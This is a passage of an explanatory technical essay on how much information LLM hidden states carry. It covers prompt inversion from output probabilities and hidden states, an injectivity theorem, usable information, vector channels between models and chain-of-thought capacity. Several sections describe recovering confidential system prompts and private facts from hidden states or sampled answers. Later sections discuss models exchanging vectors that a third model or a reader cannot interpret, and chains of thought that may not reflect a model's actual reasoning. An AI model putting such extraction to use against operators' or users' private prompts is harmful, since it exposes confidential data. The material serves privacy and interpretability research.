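The table gives the percentage of prompts each method recovered exactly on the test set Morris and colleagues used. The "Text only" method uses the model's written output and no probabilities.

| What the decoder received | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution (Morris and colleagues) | 26.6 | 23.4 |
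| Text only | 41.0 | 21.1 |
| 16 distributions | 44.7 | 40.5 |
| 32 distributions, decoder trained on 16 | 51.2 | 45.4 |
| 64 distributions, decoder trained on 32 | not reported | 51.1 |

The decoder's advantage over the text-only method was largest on prompts unlike the training data. For code requests to the chat model, the text-only method recovered 16.9 percent exactly, and the decoder with 64 distributions recovered 60.5 percent. For conversational requests, the figures were 1.2 and 13.0 percent. An instruction-trained Llama 3 model was harder to invert, with at most 32.6 percent of prompts recovered on the main test set. Nazir and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained more thoroughly to follow instructions safely.

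On the base model, text gave much better prompt recovery than a single distribution (41.0 against 26.6 percent), even though a distribution has thousands of independent numbers. The main obstacle therefore seems to be the decoder, since a perfect decoder could identify the prompt from one distribution if each prompt led to a different one.

### Why different prompts almost never share a state

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in an idealized transformer, almost surely, no two different prompts produce the same final hidden state at their last positions. The function from a prompt to that hidden state is therefore injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. This holds even though many steps inside a transformer discard information. For example, rescaling a vector to a standard length removes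 its original length, and attention averages many positions into one vector.

The proof is about which weights would give two different prompts the same final hidden state. Suppose a toy model has one weight w, and its final hidden state is 2w for prompt A and w² for prompt B. The two states are equal only if w is 0 or 2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either value.

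Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for a real transformer, the squared distance between the states of two prompts is a real-analytic function of all the weights. This means that near every point it equals a power series, as polynomials and exponentials do. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the two points on the line in the toy model.

The proof only has to give one choice of weights that separates the two prompts to show that the difference between their last states isn't zero for all weights. If the prompts end in different tokens, it turns off the layers, so that the last state is just the last token's vector plus a vector for its position. If the prompts differ earlier, it sets one attention head to copy the first differing token to the end. The last states differ in both cases, so randomly drawn weights separate the two prompts with probability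 one. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so randomly drawn weights also separate all pairs of them at once with probability one.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps, provided the step sizes are strictly between 0 and 1. Under this condition, a training step cannot squeeze a region of weights with volume into a set without any. For example, take a single weight w with the loss ½(w − 3)². A step of size 0.5 moves w to (w + 3)/2, which halves the distance between any two starting values but never merges them. A step of size 1 would move every starting value to 3.

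The theorem's assumptions are mild, but they exclude some cases. The activation function in the feed-forward network must be real-analytic. This part of the argument fails for a function that is flat over a whole range, such as one that turns every negative number into zero, because two states could then agree over a large region of weights. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama 3, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, use real-analytic functions. A developer could create collisions deliberately by giving two tokens the same vector. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, on the full dataset or in batches, but developers usually train with Adam, which rescales each step. It also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round.

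### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in trained models, which use rounded numbers. They took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, code and other text, compared the last-position states of all 5 billion or so pairs, and found no matches. They counted two states as equal if they were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The closest prompts they inspected were nearly identical pieces of code that differed in a few blank lines at the end.

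They also took the 10 prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared all the resulting states, more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again, no two matched. Storing the weights at lower precision, in 4 or 8 bits, caused no collisions in the models they tried.

These tests can't show that a state holds hundreds of bits. Among 5 billion random pairs, a chance match becomes likely only if the states take fewer than about 5 billion different values, which is 32 bits of entropy. For 343 billion pairs, the threshold is about 38 bits. The tests also cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the evidence for the larger claim has to come from the theorem and the recovery experiments.

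Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different passages from Wikipedia, each 50 tokens long, and added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy animal to the end of each. The predicted next token was always "dog", so nobody could tell from it which passage came before. But the two closest final hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B were 6.2 apart, so every passage produced a different state.

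### Rebuilding the text from hidden states

Each hidden state belongs to only one prompt, but finding that prompt by trying every possible one would take far too long. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this search by using the hidden states at every position of one layer. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the algorithm can work from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until the model reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and does the same for each later position. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V attempts, compared with up to Vᵀ for a search over whole prompts.

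To decide which tokens to try next, the algorithm also uses gradients, which indicate how to change a candidate's vector to bring the model's state closer to the target. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, in 28 seconds each on average, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 test prompts of 10 tokens in about nine minutes each, trying about 270 candidates (0.21 percent of the vocabulary) for each prompt token.

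Nikolaou and colleagues prove that recovery still works if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the closest two candidate states at that position. Their method recovered a list of 100 random tokens as reliably as ordinary sentences, and faster.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower method to see where such recovery goes wrong. SIPIT checks an actual token at every step of its search, while their method adjusts a free vector until the model's state is close to the target and only then looks for a token with a similar vector. In GPT-2, it recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly when checking the 2,000 nearest tokens, and 97.5 percent when checking 10,000. They also doubled the number of adjustment steps for the second test, but they credit the longer list for the gain because extra steps didn't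 bring the missed tokens close enough to be checked.

Most errors involved common function words, whose vectors lie close together, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. SIPIT recovered every prompt in the comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

With the slower method, anyone who has the weights can check a reconstruction without seeing the original prompt. After choosing each token, the method runs the model on the text so far and compares the result with the target state. The accumulated difference was around 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts and ended up about ten billion times larger for prompts with an error.

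Both algorithms need the weights and the hidden states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient exact method that uses only the last state. They also conclude that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states should, for legal purposes, treat them as the user's own text. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) applies the same conclusion to systems that cache, log or compress these states. In a 2024 opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner doubted that weights contain personal data, but that opinion doesn't cover states a model computes from a live prompt.

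### From states to output probabilities

The last step of the computation could still map two prompts to the same output, because rescaling the last vector discards its length and the softmax can discard one more dimension. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the theorem to the full next-token distribution.

Most of the original proof carries over because the output layer is also real-analytic. The new step is choosing weights that give two prompts different output distributions. The proof starts with weights that already separate the prompts' hidden states, then sets the first row of the output matrix to one rescaled state, the second row to the other, and all remaining rows to zero. Token 1 then gets the highest score after one prompt and token 2 after the other, so the distributions differ.

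Hu and colleagues sketch this result as a direct consequence of the earlier proof, and it also assumes exact arithmetic. If it holds, a complete distribution identifies the prompt, and Morris and colleagues failed to recover 73 percent of prompts exactly because their decoder was limited or the numbers were rounded.

### The recomputation argument

The following argument about ineffability is an inference from these results, not a published finding. Anyone with the weights can recompute every hidden state from the transcript, so a state can't have more entropy than the transcript. If different transcripts always give different states, the two entropies are equal.

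A 50-token prompt has 150 bits of entropy if each token carries 3 bits, which is close to what Kuratov and colleagues measured for books. The final hidden state then also has 150 bits of entropy, although the vector takes up 65,536 bits of memory. Even if the 50 tokens were random, its entropy would be only 848 bits.

Suppose the model repeats its 50-token prompt word for word. Anyone with the weights can then run the model on those tokens and obtain every hidden state at every layer. On Ji and colleagues' entropy measure, the state has a richness of 150 bits and an ineffability of zero, so the repeated prompt counts as a complete report of the state even though it doesn't describe the model.

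The closest published argument to this one concerns probes, small networks that researchers train to read a property out of a model's vectors. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues considered BERT, an older model that turns a sentence into one vector per word. They assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, and concluded that the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

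There are good reasons to find the result absurd when it is applied to a model's reports about its own hidden states. Llama and Qwen would repeat a prompt in identical words, although their hidden states have different numbers and meanings. A listener could tell those states apart only by using the models' weights. The argument also implies that every true self-report is worthless. If a model correctly explained how it reached its answer, a listener with the transcript and weights would gain zero bits, because the prompt already contained that information. Yet researchers who have the transcript and weights still spend years working out what hidden states represent.

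A defender could reply that people often report a state by naming its cause. Most listeners learn a good deal about how a speaker feels from "I just bit into a lemon" because they can imagine doing the same, though someone who has never tasted anything sour learns very little. A second copy of a model is the ideal recipient for such a report, since reading the prompt puts it into exactly the same state. The state would then not be ineffable, even on Jakab's stricter definition.

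But entering a state isn't the same as knowing what it is like or being able to answer questions about it. The second copy would find the state as hard to describe as the first copy does.

### What a listener without the weights lacks

The argument depends heavily on the listener having the weights. A listener who has only the prompt needs some other way to specify the hidden state. Ji and colleagues' second measure, conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that would produce the hidden state from the prompt.

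Such a program could contain the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, about 8 billion numbers of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits. For a single final hidden state, writing out the vector itself would be far shorter. The vector takes at most 65,536 bits, about 440 times the 150 bits in the prompt. Including the weights is shorter only if the listener wants the hidden states at all 32 layers for more than about 61,000 positions. Regularities in the states could make the shortest program even shorter.

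Someone who already has the weights needs only a short program that runs them on the prompt to compute the state. The same report therefore communicates the state almost fully to a listener with the weights, but leaves up to 65,536 bits unspecified for a listener without them. The measure accounts for what the listener knows about the model, but not for whether the listener could understand the state.

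### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer with limited abilities. Let Y be what the observer wants to know, X what the observer sees, and F the set of prediction rules the observer can use. Each rule takes X, or no input, and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y.

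For each rule, take −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true value of Y and average over all cases. H_F(Y|X) is the lowest average that any rule in F achieves when it sees X, and H_F(Y) is the lowest when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|X).

The observer must be able to ignore X, so this quantity is never negative. If F contains every possible rule, the quantity equals Shannon's mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as a generalization of Shannon information that depends on the observer.

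Suppose someone flips two fair coins, and Y is whether they match. The coins determine Y, so they carry 1 bit of Shannon information about it. But an observer who can use the first coin and not the second gets no usable information about Y, because a match is equally likely whether the first coin shows heads or tails. If a friend looks at both coins and writes "same" or "different" on a card, the card gives the observer 1 bit of usable information, though it adds no Shannon information to the coins.

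Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA. The encrypted text has as much Shannon information about the message's subject as the original, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a human reader can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it, so decryption increases the usable information. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality still holds for Shannon information and has no counterpart for usable information.

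Usable information also depends on direction. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. The input of such a function can give an observer plenty of usable information about the output, while the output gives almost none about the input. The asymmetry is milder for hidden states. One run of the model computes them from the prompt, but no known method recovers the prompt both exactly and quickly from the last state alone.

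When Nazir and colleagues recovered prompts from output probabilities, they always had the target model pick its most probable token, so the prompt determined every later distribution. If the first distribution already identifies the prompt, the later ones add no Shannon information. Yet exact recovery from the chat model rose from 24.3 percent with one compressed distribution to 51.1 percent with 64. The later steps made information that was already present easier for the decoder to use.

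Pimentel and colleagues found the same effect when probing BERT's vectors. In their English data, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, and the probe reduced it to 0.23 bits. But in six of eleven languages, the probe did slightly worse with BERT's vectors than with simple word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. In Shannon's sense, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about part of speech than the word vectors, because they determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues blame limited training data and call for a proper definition of how easily information can be extracted, which they say Xu and colleagues may already have provided.

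### Ineffability for a particular listener

This suggests measuring a state's ineffability by how uncertain a given listener remains about it after the report. Xu and colleagues don't discuss ineffability, so this too is an inference.

Once the model has repeated its prompt, a listener who has the weights can rerun it and recover all 4,096 numbers in the final hidden state. But those numbers are unlabeled, so a listener who wants to know whether the model is about to guess or to answer from reliable knowledge can't use them without a probe that reads confidence from them. A model that outputs "I'm guessing" gives this listener up to 1 bit of usable information, if such statements reliably match its state.

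A single report can also leave the listener worse off. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a version of the measure for individual cases, which can be negative. Suppose the listener thinks the model is equally likely to be guessing or to know the answer, then raises the probability that it knows to 90 percent after a confident report. If the model was actually guessing, the listener's surprise at the truth rises from 1 bit to 3.3 bits, so the report was worth −2.3 bits. Averaged over all reports, a listener who uses the best available rule is never worse off, because they can always ignore the reports.

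This definition avoids the absurd conclusion, but it makes a state's ineffability depend on the listener's tools and on the question the listener asks. A better probe would make the same state less ineffable without any change to the model. People who think of ineffability as a property of the experience itself will object to that. Ji and colleagues' account already makes ineffability depend partly on the listener, since it holds that people who resemble each other communicate their experiences more easily.

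### Hidden prompts

Even in Shannon's sense, the recomputation argument requires the complete transcript, which users of deployed systems often don't have. Companies that build on a model usually put instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. If the system prompt is 500 tokens long and each token carries 3 bits, the hidden states can carry up to 1,500 bits that the visible conversation doesn't determine, minus whatever the answers reveal.

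*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studied models that carry a recurrent state, a memory that they update as they read. The researchers used partial and noisy observations of that state to recover private facts, response rules and personal attributes from confidential prompts. The information persisted after further, public conversation.

Hidden instructions leave the user uncertain about the model's state, but the user lacks only ordinary text, so the state isn't ineffable in any interesting way. The operator who wrote the instructions can recompute everything, and the model could remove the user's uncertainty by quoting them. The model's answers may also reveal the instructions. Hu and colleagues show that, averaged over all possible answers, the system prompt that produced a model's sampled answers predicts them better than any other prompt does, so in principle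 enough answers would identify it.

### Rounding

The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, but a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values. A final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 such numbers, so it can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. There are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than that, and the model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Some long prompts must therefore lead to exactly the same final hidden state. Almost all of these prompts are strings of random tokens, and at ordinary lengths there are enough possible hidden states for each prompt to have its own.

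Rounding also weakens the claim that a listener can recompute the state exactly, because a rerun on another machine gives a slightly different vector. If this randomly changes the last bit of each of the 4,096 entries, the state contains 4,096 bits that nobody can work out from the transcript and weights, about 27 times the 150 bits that came from the prompt.

The entropy measure counts those 4,096 bits as ineffable, but not the prompt's 150 bits. The prompt's bits matter more, because a listener learns nothing from rounding noise about what the model is doing. A measure of usable information about some property of interest would ignore the noise, as SIPIT does when it accepts small errors in the states.

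### Images

Many current models also accept pictures. The hidden state is still a function of the input and the weights, so anyone who has the picture, the text and the model can recompute it. But when the prompt includes a picture, the model can no longer repeat the prompt in words.

A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, takes 24 million bits, or 2.4 million after tenfold compression. That is still about 37 times the nominal size of one final hidden state with 4,096 entries. While a short text prompt limits the entropy of the state to a few hundred bits, with a photograph the only limit is the size of the vector. If the state were full, describing it completely in ordinary text, at 3 bits per token, would take nearly 22,000 tokens. Someone who had the weights but not the picture could then not recover most of the state from an answer of normal length.

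Kuratov and colleagues' experiments with text suggest that an image fills only a small part of that capacity. Nikolaou and colleagues leave image models as an open problem, so their theorem doesn't establish whether different pictures lead to different states. If a single final hidden state is stored at 16 bits per entry, some different photographs must lead to the same state, because there are far more possible photographs than states.

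## Packing text into one vector, and models that exchange vectors

To measure how much information a model can use from a vector such as a hidden state, you have to put a known amount in and see how much the model gets out. The vector's storage size and the entropy of the text behind it don't show this. Kuratov and colleagues ran such a test by searching for a single input vector from which a language model can reproduce a whole passage of text.

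### A passage in one vector

Kuratov and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and put one extra vector in front of the passage, where a token's vector would normally go. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 entries, which start out random. The model predicts each token of the passage from the extra vector and the earlier tokens, and an optimizer adjusts the entries to improve the predictions. The optimizer runs for up to 5,000 rounds and starts over for every passage. With the larger models, the longest passages took 10 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

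A vector passes the test if the model's most probable token is correct at more than 99 percent of positions. At each position the model sees the true earlier tokens, even where its own prediction was wrong, so an error doesn't affect later predictions. For a passage of 1,568 tokens, a vector can pass with up to 15 errors.

Kuratov and colleagues used texts from Project Gutenberg books, which the models may have seen in training, and from fan fiction published after October 2024, which they could not have seen. They also made random texts by drawing words from a list of 100,000. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

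| Text | Longest passage (tokens) | Extra tokens predicted correctly | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

Books and fan fiction gave nearly the same results, so the model wasn't relying on memorized books. The third column excludes the tokens the model would have predicted correctly without the vector. The information gain is the passage's code length without the vector minus its code length with it.

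The random passages were about half as long, but the gain was almost the same, because random words are harder to predict and each token uses more of the vector's capacity. When a passage was too long to fit, the vector still shortened its code by about the same number of bits. The vector's capacity therefore seems fixed for a given model, whatever the text is about.

### How full the vector is

The Llama-3.1-8B vector uses roughly 4,900 of its 65,536 bits, or about 7 percent. Measured in tokens, it is 41 percent full, with 1,568 tokens out of a nominal limit of about 3,860. The token figure is higher because the limit assumes that every token carries 17 bits, while a token from a book carries only about 3.

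These figures may be in nats, which machine-learning software usually uses for code lengths, rather than bits. A word picked at random from a list of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, so 4,541 bits would encode about 273 such words. The 792 tokens would then average nearly three per word, which seems high for a vocabulary as large as Llama 3's. If the figures are in nats, the gain for books would be about 7,000 bits, or 11 percent of the vector's storage. Most of the storage would be unused either way.

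The remaining capacity is unused only by this model. A programmer could write almost any 65,536 bits into the 4,096 numbers and read them back exactly. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much information a frozen language model can turn into correct predictions. This is usable information in Xu and colleagues' sense, with the model as the observer.

The size of a vector is a poor guide to how much text a model can recover from it. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B both have vectors with 2,048 entries, but from one vector Pythia reproduced at most 160 tokens of a book and Llama 512. Kuratov and colleagues suspect that better training explains the difference. The number of tokens grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, at least for small numbers. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens.

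The nominal ratio is 3,860 tokens per vector, but the experiment measured about 1,570 for book text and 790 for random words. That is how much text the model would have to write to report the contents of one such vector.

### An optimized vector is not a thought

This is the capacity of a vector that an optimizer built for one purpose, not of one that a model produced from text. The vector is also an input, so all 32 layers process it and later positions can use the results, which isn't true of a final hidden state.

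When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search for the same passage from different random starting points, the resulting vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. They also tested points on the straight line between two vectors for the same passage, and in every case they examined, the model made errors somewhere along the line. Having many unrelated vectors for one passage wastes capacity and means that a small change to a working vector can introduce errors.

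The vector also doesn't save space, though it holds a lot of text for a single vector. At 16 bits per entry, it takes up more storage than the passage, which is about 0.8 times the vector's size. A standard compression program such as zlib shrinks the same kind of book text by a factor of 2.3, and a small language model combined with a coding scheme shrinks it by a factor of 6.8.

### The part of a natural state that can become words

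There is no comparable measurement in bits for states that a model forms by itself. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where they looked for the part of a hidden state that a model can put into words, mainly using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer, they measured how small changes to a hidden state affect the scores of the next and later tokens, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gives one direction per vocabulary token, and moving a state along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token at some point. The verbalizable part of a state is its best approximation using a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

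To test whether the verbalizable part of a concept vector affects what the model reports, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the vector for its chosen item with the vector for another. The verbalizable part held only 6 to 7 percent of a typical concept vector's variance, but swapping just that part put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remaining 93 percent or so, scaled to the same strength, did so in only 5 percent.

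The verbalizable part is also small in absolute terms. About 25 of the directions are active in a typical state, and they account for at most 10 percent of the state's variance beyond what random directions would. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words showed up at any moment.

These shares don't measure information. A radio station may supply a tiny part of the power that an antenna picks up and still carry all of the news. Gurnee and colleagues don't give a limit in bits, but a rough one is possible. With a vocabulary the size of Llama-3.1-8B's, choosing 25 tokens takes about 340 bits, ignoring how strongly each one is active. That is about as much information as 20 random tokens or 110 tokens of book text can carry. The real number is probably lower, since active words tend to be related, as "shark" is to "whale" and "ocean".

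If that estimate is anywhere near right, a short paragraph could name everything in the verbalizable part of a state, and most of what stays unsaid lies outside that part. Some of that remainder can still become reportable when the model is asked about it. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it had information about their length, although no numbers appeared in the verbalizable part. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and the model answered correctly.

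Removing the strongest verbalizable directions also made Sonnet 4.5 write about its own processing in a more detached and mechanical way, though still fluently. Its descriptions of what another person was feeling changed in the same way, so the change doesn't show that its accounts of itself are accurate. The method is also biased, because it counts a concept as verbalizable only if the concept corresponds to a single token.

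### Connecting two models without text

If text limits how much information one model can send another, two models should do better when one passes its vectors directly to the other. The method in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) pauses model B at one layer and either adds a hidden state from model A to B's own, averages the two, or replaces B's with A's. Model B then continues from that layer. The system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) passes final hidden states through a trained adapter, a small network that converts them for the receiver.

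Other systems pass the key-value cache between models. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned conversion.

A receiver with the same weights could rebuild the sender's cache by reading the same text. If it has that text, passing it the cache saves computation and may make the information easier to use, but adds no new information. The text channel could be the limit only if the sender passes on less than it has read, as in a summary, or if the sender has information that is hard to write down.

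### A cache against the source document

*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) compared the two channels using two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The sender read a short passage containing the answer to a question. The receiver read the same passage with the answer blanked out, then had to answer the question. In the main experiment, the receiver kept its own cache and could also attend to the sender's. The table gives the share of 200 questions the receiver answered correctly.

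| What the receiver had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Passage with the answer blanked out | 18.0% |
| The same, plus the sender's cache | 55.5% |
| The same, plus the sender's cache and a trained adapter | 69.5% |
| The full passage as text | 66.5% |

As a check, Deng and colleagues also gave the receiver a cache that the sender had computed from the blanked-out passage. Accuracy stayed between 9 and 20 percent, so the improvement came from what the sender had read.

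The cache takes up about 229,000 bits of storage per token, some 13,000 times the most that one token of text can carry. The bit count follows from the model's published dimensions, which imply a key and a value of 256 entries each at every one of its 28 layers, with 16 bits per entry. Yet the untrained receiver did worse with the cache than with the text, and the trained one did better by only 6 questions out of 200. Deng and colleagues call the 6-question difference a tie because its standard error is 4.7 percentage points and they ran the experiment only once.

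Even the tie slightly overstates how well the cache does, because the adapter changes how the receiver computes its queries, keys and values, and the receiver that read the full text had no such training. The sender's cache also covers a passage that contains the answer word for word, and Deng and colleagues found that copying accounts for some, but not all, of the correct answers.

They also tried hidden states instead of the cache, overwriting the receiver's hidden states at the blanked-out positions in one layer with the sender's. Without any training, the receiver then answered up to 57.5 percent of 120 questions correctly, compared with 20 percent with no help and 74.2 percent when it read the full passage. Hidden states therefore closed at most about two thirds of the gap. Deng and colleagues describe the best result as matching the full passage, but their figure of 74.2 percent for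 hidden states covers only the 89 questions that the receiver could answer from the full passage, and reading the passage scores 100 percent on those by definition. The method also relied on information that a real system wouldn't have, because the researchers had worked out where the answer was by comparing the two passages.

### Vectors that only a near copy can read

Replacing the receiver's own cache, instead of adding the sender's beside it, failed. Deng and colleagues swapped each of the receiver's keys for the most similar key the same model had produced on other texts. The replacements were quite close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the same direction), but the receiver answered none of the 200 questions correctly. With its own exact keys restored, it scored 66.5 percent again.

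Deng and colleagues attribute this to how attention uses keys. A softmax compares every key with every other one, so a small error can change which key scores highest and direct attention to the wrong token. A hidden state tolerates larger errors because it passes through a calculation that is less sensitive to them.

The sender also has to be very similar to the receiver. The trained adapter worked when the sender's cache had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 to the receiver's own, but at 0.9933 it did no better than the control. When the sender was GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model from a different family, the receiver answered between 1 and 8 percent of the questions correctly, fewer than with no cache, although it could have read a sentence written by GPT-Neo without difficulty.

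Ji and colleagues allow for this, since they say that communication between similar brains can lose less information than communication between different ones. The difference is more extreme for language models. Two copies of the same model can exchange millions of bits that are meaningless to a third model, while ordinary text carries far fewer bits but works for all three.

### Where the speed comes from

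Passing vectors does save time. To send a 500-token message as text, the sender has to run 500 times in sequence, and the receiver then has to process the text. A cache is ready as soon as the sender has finished reading its input.

Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, built a system for models that have read different things, in which a trained adapter converts the sender's cache into a summary of what the receiver doesn't already have. In early experiments, they reported 8.5 times the speed of communication by text, with accuracy gains of 7.5 percent in F1 score and 23 percent in exact matches. Their adapter takes 13 megabytes, while an earlier system, Cache-to-Cache, used one of 956 megabytes and required both models to have read the same context.

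Rossi and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the information lost in text, but the adapter may also contribute. It is a network trained on examples of the task, so it may have learned what information usually helps the receiving model, which a text message between two unchanged models can't supply. The speed also doesn't depend on the vectors containing anything extra, since a cache that held exactly the same information as the text would be just as fast to send.

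The same problem affects systems whose models all have the same information. In *Think Before You Speak* (2026), two models read the same prompt independently, and the system mixes their caches into one, using a single number to set the proportions. Any improvement in the receiver's answer comes from the other model's processing of the prompt rather than from information the prompt didn't contain.

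### Messages about the wrong problem

A message can also improve the receiver's answers for reasons unrelated to its content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this in LatentMAS, a system whose sender works through 40 steps in vectors, without writing tokens, and passes its cache to the receiver. They compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, the right message, and a message about a different problem from the same test. If only the content mattered, a message about the wrong problem shouldn't help.

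The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no message, for two sizes of Qwen3. GSM8K contains school math problems, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

| Test and model | Right message | Message about another problem | Difference due to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, 4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
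| GSM8K, 8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

On MATH-500, the smaller model kept more than half of its gain when the cache it received came from an unrelated problem, and the larger model kept nearly all of its gain. Such a cache may change how the receiver approaches its task, or simply give it more to compute with, but it contains no information about the problem at hand.

On GSM8K, the content of the messages raised the small model's accuracy by about 5 points, but receiving any message at all lowered it by about 6. The channel therefore seemed to give no overall benefit, and an evaluation of final accuracy alone would have missed both effects.

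The samples were small. On MATH-500, the 15-point gain is nine more correct answers out of 60, and the uncertainty range for the part due to content is 0.4 to 12.5 points. For the larger model, the part due to content is compatible with zero. Zhang and Emu didn't compare the vectors with text either, so their audit can show how much of a gain came from the message's content but not whether text would have worked as well.

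They also tested whether a second model was needed. With the same amount of computation, the small receiver did about as well on GSM8K with its own vector message as with the sender's. But on MATH-500, the larger receiver did 10 points better with the sender's message than with its own, even though the sender's content itself had seemed to matter little.

### Whether text was the limit

Yingzhuo Liu reviewed eighteen methods of this kind in *Beyond tokens* (2026) and concluded that the evidence doesn't show that vectors generally beat text. The best case for them is between compatible models, when generating or reading text takes a lot of computation and moving the vectors uses fewer resources than the computation they replace. Deng and colleagues also cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026), in which a vector channel matched text but never did better.

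One would expect this if the models' tasks rarely require more than text can carry. The answers in Deng and colleagues' test are at most four words long and fit into a handful of tokens, so the extra capacity of a channel with tens of millions of bits goes unused. A better test of the limit would give the sender something that takes a long time to write down, such as a photograph, and would give the text and the vectors the same training and computation. It would also ask the receiver about details chosen only after the message arrives, so that the sender couldn't know in advance which few words to send.

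## Long chains of thought

Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text extends the computation, because each new token starts another pass through all the layers, which can build on the results of earlier passes. It can also let a reader see how the model is approaching the problem. A chain may do one of these well and the other badly, so better answers don't show that the chain accurately describes the model's approach.

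### How long a chain must be to match one vector

Kuratov and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B can use about 4,900 bits from one vector. At 1 bit per token, a chain of thought needs about 4,900 tokens to carry that much. It needs about 16,000 at 0.3 bits per token, the rate of the models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Matching the vector's full storage size of 65,536 bits at that rate would take about 218,000 tokens, more than Llama-3.1-8B can process at once.

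Ordinary chat models write much shorter chains. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three such models competition math problems. Their chains averaged 558 tokens on the simplest problems and 839 on those with the most steps. At 1 bit per token, even the longer chains carry only about 17 percent of the 4,900 bits.

Reasoning models write far more. According to DeepSeek's model card, R1-0528, a 2025 version of its reasoning model, averages 23,000 tokens per question on a high-school mathematics competition, up from 12,000 for the previous version. At 0.3 bits per token, 23,000 tokens carry about 6,900 bits, more than Kuratov and colleagues recovered from one vector.

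This compares only capacities. A chain of thought about a geometry problem uses its bits for geometry and need not describe the contents of any particular vector.

### New hidden states with every token

A longer chain of thought gives a model more text to report with, but it also adds to what there is to report. Each token that Llama-3.1-8B writes adds 32 new hidden states, which take about 2.1 million bits to store. After 4,900 tokens, the new states take up about 10 billion bits, while the text carries about 4,900. Measured this way, the ratio stays at roughly two million to one however long the model writes.

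Anyone with the prompt, the chain and the weights can recompute all the internal states the model had while writing the chain. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word, and only what is on the board lasts to the next interval.

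For a reader with the weights, the gap in Shannon's sense therefore stays at zero however long the chain gets, apart from rounding noise. For a reader without them, the gap can grow by up to 2.1 million bits per token until the chain reaches about 61,000 tokens. It then stops growing, because describing the weights takes fewer bits.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

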